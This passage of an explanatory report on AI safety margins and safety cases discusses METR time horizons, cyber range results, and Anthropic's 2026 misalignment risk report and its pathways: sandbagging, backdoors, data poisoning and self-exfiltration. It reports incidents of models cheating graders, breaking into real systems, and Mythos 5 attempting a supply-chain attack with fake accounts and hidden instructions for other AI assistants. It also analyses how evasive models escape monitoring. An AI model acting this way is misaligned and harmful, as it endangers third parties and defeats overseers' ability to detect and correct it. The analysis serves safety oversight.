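- Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- Counting successes that the model had achieved by cheating raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, an increase of half a doubling.
- Letting the model process more text made only a modest difference beyond a certain point.
- Two other sets of software tools around the model seemed to produce worse results than METR's own.

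These checks make the elicitation correction much more credible than a round number. But they can't cover methods METR had never heard of, so METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances. METR also acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

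Only three months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case that METR had projected for April. This did not refute METR's projection, which was for OpenAI's models. By November 2026, public models had passed 20 hours, and the margin that the old argument relied on no longer existed. METR had claimed only that the margin would last six months.

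### Safety buffers and early-warning tests

Frontier developers have used simpler margins since they first published safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured its margin in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to set its warning levels so that a model would become dangerous only after a further sixfold increase. The effective compute of a model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, and the remaining factor of 1.5 allowed for delays and errors.

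Compute is easy to track during training, but it measures what a developer puts into a model rather than what the model can do. A finished model can also become more capable as people find better prompts and tools. Developers have therefore defined buffers in months as well as in compute, and retested models after a set period even without further training.

An early-warning test is one that a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous. When a model passes, the developer tests it more thoroughly or prepares safeguards. To set the warning level in the worked example, the developer starts with the lowest plausible danger level, 108 hours, and halves it to 54 to allow for possible under-elicitation. The developer then divides by the growth expected before the next test.

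| Time between tests | Growth in that time | Measured horizon that should set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 45 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 17 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5 hours |

A 27-hour model would be just below the alarm if the developer tested every three months, but well above it if the developer tested every six. The interval used to set the alarm should also include the time needed to respond to it. If installing safeguards takes two months, a developer that tests quarterly should use the row for five months (not shown), which puts the alarm at about 21 hours.

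In 2024, Goemans and colleagues built a similar idea into their template for a cyber inability argument, which Barrett and colleagues later examined. The safety case's author identifies ways in which attackers might use the model, derives proxy tasks from them, tests the model on those tasks and links the results back to the risk. The margin comes from choosing tasks that are clearly easier than a real attack. If a model fails at them despite serious efforts to help it succeed, it should also fail at the attack. Tasks as hard as the attack itself leave no margin, because the developer would learn of the danger only once the model could already carry out the attack.

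### Attacker effort as the scale

When a model already has a dangerous ability, a developer can still measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues set out an argument of this kind in 2025. Testers play the part of attackers and record the effort they need to obtain forbidden help. To predict the resulting harm, analysts combine this measurement with estimates of how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Testing continues after release, and if the effort falls too far, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. This is a control argument, and its margin is the difference between the effort needed to get past the safeguards and the effort below which harm becomes unacceptable.

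The company with the customer-account agent could use this scale, although a margin in ability doesn't help it. Suppose hired testers need 400 hours to find a trick that makes the agent pay a false refund. If fraudsters value their time at £20 an hour, finding it costs them £8,000. A successful fraud brings in £500, so a trick that worked only once would cost 16 times what it earned, which is a margin of 4 doublings.

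But a trick that works once can probably work again. In the agent's argument tree, staff have to stop each new kind of failure before it causes more than 10 serious errors. Ten frauds would bring in £5,000 for £8,000 of work, so the margin shrinks to a factor of 1.6. If real fraudsters were twice as quick as the testers, there would be no margin. If staff took 100 frauds to notice, fraudsters would earn £50,000 for the same work. The quickest way to widen the margin may therefore be to detect fraud sooner, not to make the agent harder to fool.

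Attacker effort can also collapse overnight. Once somebody publishes a working trick, the next fraudster needs a few minutes to copy it.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A safety margin is only as reliable as the measurements near the top of the scale. By May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because models were completing too many of its existing tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is almost two and a half doublings above the estimate. If the 27-hour figure in the worked example were as uncertain, that uncertainty alone would raise U from 3 to about 5.5, far more than the margin.

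Noise on this scale also makes progress hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original figure, but the tasks had changed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

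Harder tasks restored some of the range, but they are expensive. To time two people on each of 50 tasks at the assumed danger level of 432 hours, METR would have to pay for 43,200 hours of skilled work, more than 20 years of one person's time. Nobody is likely to test a model directly at that level, so the author has to extrapolate to it.

Cheating adds another uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A safety case author should therefore calculate the margin twice, counting cheating runs first as failures and then as successes, and explain any difference in the verdict.

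### A jump on the hardest cyber range

Estimating expected progress is the step most likely to go wrong, because an average rate does not allow for a sudden jump. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported such a jump. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra.

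Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the institute had planted for models to find, but this one did not. The institute spent five months building it, and its chief executive said he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12.

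A developer who had only Sol's results could have argued that its models were comfortably below this level. But Sol's score would have been zero whether success was one model away or ten. If testers record how many steps of an attack each model completes, they may see models getting close to completing it before one does. They should also check whether the weaker model had a fair chance. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the institute said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompts. Some of the apparent jump may therefore have come from weak elicitation of the older model.

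The same two models differed little on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success of 94% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on short challenges that simulate network attacks. Those challenges were too easy to separate the models, whereas Zero Energy had been too hard for Sol. An author who plotted only one of these tests would have concluded that capability had either barely changed or jumped suddenly. A usable scale needs tasks at many levels of difficulty between these two.

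Once success rates reach 100%, cost can be used to measure further improvement. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate on the attack, but according to Constantin, the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The result doesn't directly show how close the models are to causing real harm. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9 explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute could not measure how much harder Zero Energy was than its earlier range, so the results don't supply the distance that a margin calculation requires. The word "hardened" also needs a definition, because the institute thought the models had met OpenAI's criterion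 of a new attack on a hardened target, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets".

OpenAI had already stopped relying on a margin. Its cyber threshold has a "High" level and a "Critical" one, and it had placed earlier models, including Sol, at High. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had performed so well in early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. A margin argument should end this way. Once a model's highest plausible ability reaches the lowest plausible danger level, the developer should treat the model as dangerous without waiting for proof, and argue from its safeguards instead. OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating and, as Thesis9 reports, limited the version with fewer cyber restrictions to approved security users.

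### Harms that the scale does not measure

A wide margin on one scale is not evidence of a wide margin on another. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra evaded detection 52% of the time, almost the same as Sol's 51%, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The next model might instead improve mainly at evasion. METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model whose time horizon is four doublings below the dangerous level in software might already be able to persuade an employee to reveal a password. A safety case therefore needs a separate margin for each route to harm, and some routes have no scale for measuring one.

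The length of tasks a system can complete is also the wrong measure when the danger comes from simple mistakes. Nearly all of the customer-account agent's tasks are very short by METR's standard, but it has to avoid serious errors on 99.998% of them. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and says that measuring even a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

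## A published example: Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

No test measures how close an AI model is to deliberately working against the company that runs it, so a developer cannot argue that a model is a safe distance from doing so. Anthropic took a different approach in the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report. The section is more than 60 pages long and is structured as a safety case, with a formula for the risk and eight numbered claims about the formula and its parts. It has no numerical pass mark and concludes that the risk is "low".

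### What the case covers

The case covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On 15 July 2026, the report's cut-off date, Model 2 was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse at some things. According to Axios, Anthropic uses both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release Model 2. This internal use matters because a model that writes much of a company's code has many chances to tamper with that code.

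Anthropic defines a single computation in a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The definition applies even if nobody can observe the computation. It excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work.

The case is also limited to catastrophic harm, which Anthropic expects to come about in one of eight ways:

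- **Broad sandbagging:** the model puts less than full effort into safety research.
- **Targeted undermining:** it sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
- **Backdoors:** it plants code that would help future misaligned models.
- **Data poisoning:** it corrupts the training data of future models.
- **Self-exfiltration:** it copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own.
- **Rogue deployment:** it keeps running, unnoticed, inside Anthropic's systems.
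- **Interference with other developers:** it undermines research at other well-resourced AI companies.
- **Interference with governments:** it undermines decisions in major governments.

Mowshowitz finds many of these pathways almost cartoonishly villainous compared with what had just happened at OpenAI, where failures had led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He argues that most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline, was incidental, and a safety case that concentrates on intentional harm can miss such events.

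### The risk formula

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations after safeguards have had their effect. It divides this into three parts:

total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is any that a person or another AI system causes on purpose, for example by planting data in the training set. The other two parts cover misalignment that arises by itself. Anthropic divides the risk from listed pathways again:

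risk from listed pathways = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment affects so wide a range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each of these terms is a product:

risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

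Unlike the list of the customer-account agent's failures, these categories are complete by definition, because misalignment that nobody has found still belongs to one of the unknown terms. But someone has to rate the unknown terms, which is difficult, and Anthropic does so in words.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
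| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

In Claims 7 and 8, the report rates the risks from unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment as low, without dividing them into factors. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, isn't in the table but supports most of its ratings.

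### The grounds for each rating

Anthropic argued that the harm from known misalignment was small, because it could not argue that such misalignment was rare. It said the misbehaviour it had seen was concerning but not catastrophic, and that the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing their own aims. It made an exception for sandbagging, which is hard to detect. It also noted that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that occurred in tests at AISI a month earlier.

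For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence:

- Earlier Claude models had similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave widely, the results were easy to notice. (Anthropic became less sure of this after the Hugging Face hack.)
- A model is unlikely to behave badly across the board in use if it showed no sign of this in training.
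- Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for bad behaviour, gave such misalignment many chances to appear.

Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion, since anything pervasive would probably have come to light, but he doubts parts of the last argument. Anthropic thinks that models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz replies that test results would mislead most when the model is dangerously misaligned. Anthropic also thinks it unlikely that training has taught the models to do well on the assessment without making them safer, but Claude raised this possibility as a worry when Anthropic had it review the case.

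The argument about context-dependent misalignment uses similar evidence, but Anthropic is less confident in it because testers are less likely to find rare behaviour. Anthropic adds an inability argument: a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and current models are not capable enough.

An experiment in the same report shows how tests could miss this kind of misalignment. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to get the highest score by whatever means worked. It then often gamed the scoring when a task seemed to have a grader, but looked fairly well aligned when there was no sign of one. On one set of coding tasks, it gamed the scoring significantly less when researchers described the exercise as a test for that behaviour.

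Claim 5, that safeguards would prevent most of the harm, depends on four steps. A model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and staff would detect at least one and stop the rest. Even if each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%.

That chain covers only harm that Anthropic could reverse. Anthropic argues separately that it would catch self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment before either did catastrophic damage. Mowshowitz is unconvinced about self-exfiltration and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

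The arguments for Claims 7 and 8 are short. Anthropic thinks the eight pathways are sufficient because it searched carefully for others. Mowshowitz answers that a list of dangers a company has prepared for is little evidence about one it hasn't thought of. On engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to plant undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz points out that a person could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

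### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. These include reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to act. The models did badly in tests of these abilities, and Anthropic concludes that the models would struggle to misbehave for long without leaving signs.

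This matters because much of the case takes the form "we looked for severe misalignment and did not find it". Bayes' rule shows how much such a search is worth. Let p be the probability of a problem before the search and d the chance that the search would detect it. If a model without the problem always passes, the probability that remains after a clean search is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

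Suppose p is 10%. (All the probabilities in this example are invented, since Anthropic gives none.)

| Chance that the search would detect the problem | Probability of the problem after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A clean search reduces the probability by a factor of nine if the detection rate is 90%, roughly halves it at 50%, and barely changes it at 10%. The search result is the same in every row, so the board needs evidence about the detection rate as well as the result.

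Nobody knows the detection rate exactly, and a misaligned model may be good at hiding. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are misaligned, and 20 of those are good at hiding. If the search catches 10% of those 20 and 90% of the other 80, it misses 18 and 8 respectively, or 26 in total. It also passes the 900 aligned models, so a model that passes has a 26 in 926 chance, or 2.8%, of being misaligned.

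Models that hide well were a fifth of the misaligned group before the search but more than two-thirds of those the search missed. This supports Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6, the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody has noticed, the most plausible explanation is that it can evade oversight, so safeguards that rely on oversight would probably fail too.

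Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. Two independent searches, each with a 50% detection rate, would reduce the 10% to 2.7%. But if the same skill at hiding lets a model evade both, the figure stays at 5.3%. Anthropic's evidence about earlier models, its training experiments and its alignment assessment all have this weakness to some extent, because they assume that misalignment would be visible. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

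The evidence for Claim 1 is partly circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately do badly on the tests for them. Mowshowitz makes this point but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

Anthropic lists four ways the whole case might be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, recognise tests more often, or have forms of context-dependent misalignment that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Any of these first three would lower the detection rate. The fourth is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models weaker evidence. Mowshowitz thinks such a change could come well after a model gains the ability to do harm, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught would wait until it expected to succeed.

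### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made this kind of argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4. Their three general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Anthropic (2025) thought these claims gave strong reassurance about harm that would take long, reliable and undetected effort, but less about one-off actions.

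Two Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the pilot. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. It also recommended that Anthropic track incidents, run more tests and filter its training data.

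By August 2026, the claim about long tasks was out of date. Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, so Anthropic could no longer rely on models losing track of a task after half an hour. It had to rely more on the claim that models could not hide what they were doing.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
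| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It also admitted to errors that showed it was not being rigorous enough for more capable future models.

Anthropic raised its risk rating in August more because of doubt about its case than because of any single term in it. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with adding a step for uncertainty, though he would lean towards "medium". He also points out that the total could never have been "very low", because Claim 8 rates engineered misalignment alone as "low" and a sum can't be smaller than its largest part.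 Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic retrospectively changed its February rating to "low". As Mowshowitz says, nobody has strictly defined these words, so it is hard to check whether any of the ratings was right.

The incidents that prompted the change happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic. The partner's system told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it real access. Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic reported three such cases on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts.

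Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident. The first search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. One of them contained a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

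The wider search also found all four known incidents again, which gives some evidence about its detection rate. If the search has a chance d of finding any one incident, its chance of finding all four is d⁴, which is 5% when d is 0.47. Finding all four therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above about 47%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the staff who designed the search already knew about those incidents.

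In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office criticised how long the incidents had gone unnoticed. The earliest incident known at that point dated from April. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and gave no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The models needed no covert skill to escape notice for months, because nobody was looking in the right place.

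In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model concludes that an action is acceptable because it is already inclined to take it. The other was a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents, so they count as known misalignment in the formula.

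### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July, shortly after the report's cut-off date. In its incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI counted 19 cases in 122 test runs where AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its normal practice then, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off.

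In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the intended target will later install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

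Throughout the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated responses in place of the real internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

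After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that the instruction may have been weaker because it appeared in a summary, when it would normally come from the user or operator.

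Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that Mythos 5 gave. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, even though a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

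Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Mythos 5 was the worst of them. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but that may be less of an improvement than it looks, because its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment.

### Which claims the incident affects

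The incident doesn't refute Claim 1 as Anthropic words it. A covert capability is an ability to undermine oversight intentionally, and Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning where anyone could read it. But written reasoning can still mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues point to Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 also justified its actions with invalid reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the reasoning made it look acceptable. An overseer who believes the excuse misses the problem whether or not the model meant to hide anything. This lowers the detection rate in the Bayes example, where a fall from 90% to 50% raises the remaining probability of a problem from 1.1% to 5.3%. Anthropic therefore needs to support the broader claim that misbehaviour would be detected, and a lack of covert capabilities is only part of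 that support.

METR similarly worried about the pilot that a model might, without any elaborate plan, reason badly in ways testers would not notice. In Anthropic's earlier incident, the model's reasoning was visible but still unlikely to raise an alarm.

The repeated-attempts argument in Claim 5 has the same weakness. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if the model gives the same plausible excuse each time and the monitor always accepts it, Anthropic is no more likely to catch the model after 20 attempts than after one.

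Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm, still holds in its narrow form, because nobody was harmed and a failed attack on one software project is far less serious than a catastrophe. But one reason for it looks weaker. Anthropic had found it reassuring that its models misbehaved in order to finish tasks. Mythos 5 was only trying to finish a task when it deceived a stranger and tried to plant malicious code, and a more capable model with the same motive could do much more damage.

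The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is also relevant to context-dependent misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, an assessment based on questions would give a good result for a model that behaved badly on those tasks.

The July incident tested Claim 7, that the eight pathways are sufficient. Anthropic didn't write the list with the incident in mind, and the incident doesn't fit any of the pathways well. The closest is planting backdoors, but Anthropic describes that pathway as a way to help future misaligned models, and Mythos 5 was trying to get a piece of data. Anthropic can reasonably answer that the list is meant for catastrophes, though a supply-chain attack on widely used software could become one.

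Some circumstances favour Anthropic. The task was to break into a network, the cyber safeguards were off and AISI had supplied the internet connection, so the results don't show how often the model would behave badly in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, because some models also write this in real use.

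### Later disclosures and an outside review

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described smaller cases, some on US government websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

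These cases fit the "known" row of the formula, where Anthropic had already rated the likelihood as high and the harm as low, and they add to the evidence for both ratings. They also show Claude getting around restrictions during internal use, the setting that most of Claim 5 covers. None of the restrictions was a serious barrier, so the cases provide little evidence about whether Claude could get around stronger ones.

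Later that month METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but they have to trust the test results. AISI is giving METR the transcripts of the July incident for a separate independent review, which will let METR compare the argument with what a model did.

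## Reviewing the case and deciding when it no longer holds

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that this work had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people who did it had wasted that opportunity. They assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still "open", without making this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without having read the reports.

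All this happened in an organisation that had a formal scale for grading risks. Such failures are harder to catch without a clear threshold, because the reviewer has no calculation to check. A reviewer given only the word "acceptable" has to weigh a personal impression against the opinion of people who know the system far better, and will usually defer to them.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to read and written in-house. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would think about what could go wrong.

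### When authors look for support

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Practitioners have mostly accepted that the bias exists. Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN, had already described some symptoms of the bias in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), such as the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers make excuses for a flaw they found too late to fix cheaply. Practitioners usually reply that engineers who certify a product against a checklist also want it to pass, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. This reply is good only if someone does attack the argument.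 Defeaters help, but an author who wants to launch will tend to think of the ones that are easy to answer, so someone else should look for them.

The critic should start by checking the wording for claims that are too vague to test. "Testing found no evidence of serious errors" could be true after 30 tests, or after 300,000 tests marked by a program that can't recognise a serious error. "We have strong monitoring" might mean that staff find a fault within an hour, or that someone reads the complaints once a week. "The team has addressed hidden instructions" might mean that the team fixed the problem or only discussed it. Reviewers of the customer-account agent can ask the author to rewrite each such sentence so that it could turn out to be false, for example, "Staff found 9 of 10 planted faults within a day." If the author can't do this, the claim has no support yet.

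### Will AI companies write strong cases?

Some AI safety researchers think Leveson's objection is even more serious for AI. Asking researchers to argue that a model is safe may distort their judgement, and a company depends on that judgement more than on any document. These critics would rather researchers report the risks they see and gather evidence that would convince outsiders if a model were dangerous. They see little point in running a test if good results would go into the safety case but bad results would change nobody's plans.

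The sceptics also doubt that companies will produce high-assurance cases if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within a few years. Such a case would show that the chance of a catastrophe is very small. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments and deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Suppose favourable evidence lowers the estimated chance of scheming to 3%, while the company's limit for a catastrophe is 0.25%. Safeguards would then have to prevent a catastrophe in at least 11 of 12 scheming cases, and the company would have to demonstrate this against a model more skilled than its own staff. A pause until it could do so might last years. The sceptics don't expect any company to pause alone for that long, and some think that a relatively careful company shouldn't, because less careful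 ones would take the lead.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Some expect safety cases to help mainly by clarifying their authors' thinking, since an author who has to argue about failures too rare to show up in tests may start to design against them. Others think it reasonable to require a company to explain why a potentially dangerous product is safe. Even supporters worry about the cost, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that it may need many safety cases. Hardly anyone expects a convincing case soon for AI far more capable than people.

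Two companies faced this choice in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, this followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the Astra model might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to pause its own most capable models if the safeguards in its risk report were followed.

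OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a law forcing it to. But two weeks is much shorter than the years the sceptics have in mind, and the company stopped only after its models had broken into somebody else's systems.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September would move the safety argument earlier, to the training stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This makes sense because a model can do harm during training, when it acts inside the company's own systems. OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredictable complexity.

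The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for a Chinese financial news site, describes what OpenAI wants the documentation to cover:

- **Alignment training:** Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** Several layers of security surround the model, testers keep attacking them, and the company stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
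- **Monitoring:** Priority alerts have a deadline, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges one in time.

A second team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond to the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The company has a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a previously unknown security flaw, might invalidate it. After a serious incident, it investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

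A run goes ahead unless a leader objects, so the veto takes the place of a pass mark. This is better than a vote because one worried leader can stop a run. However, everyone with a veto works for the company and has some interest in its models coming out on time. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leaders of a run accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

A dissent report also needs someone willing to write it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives by email months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule. Under the September guidelines, the training team would at least have had to answer such a warning in writing.

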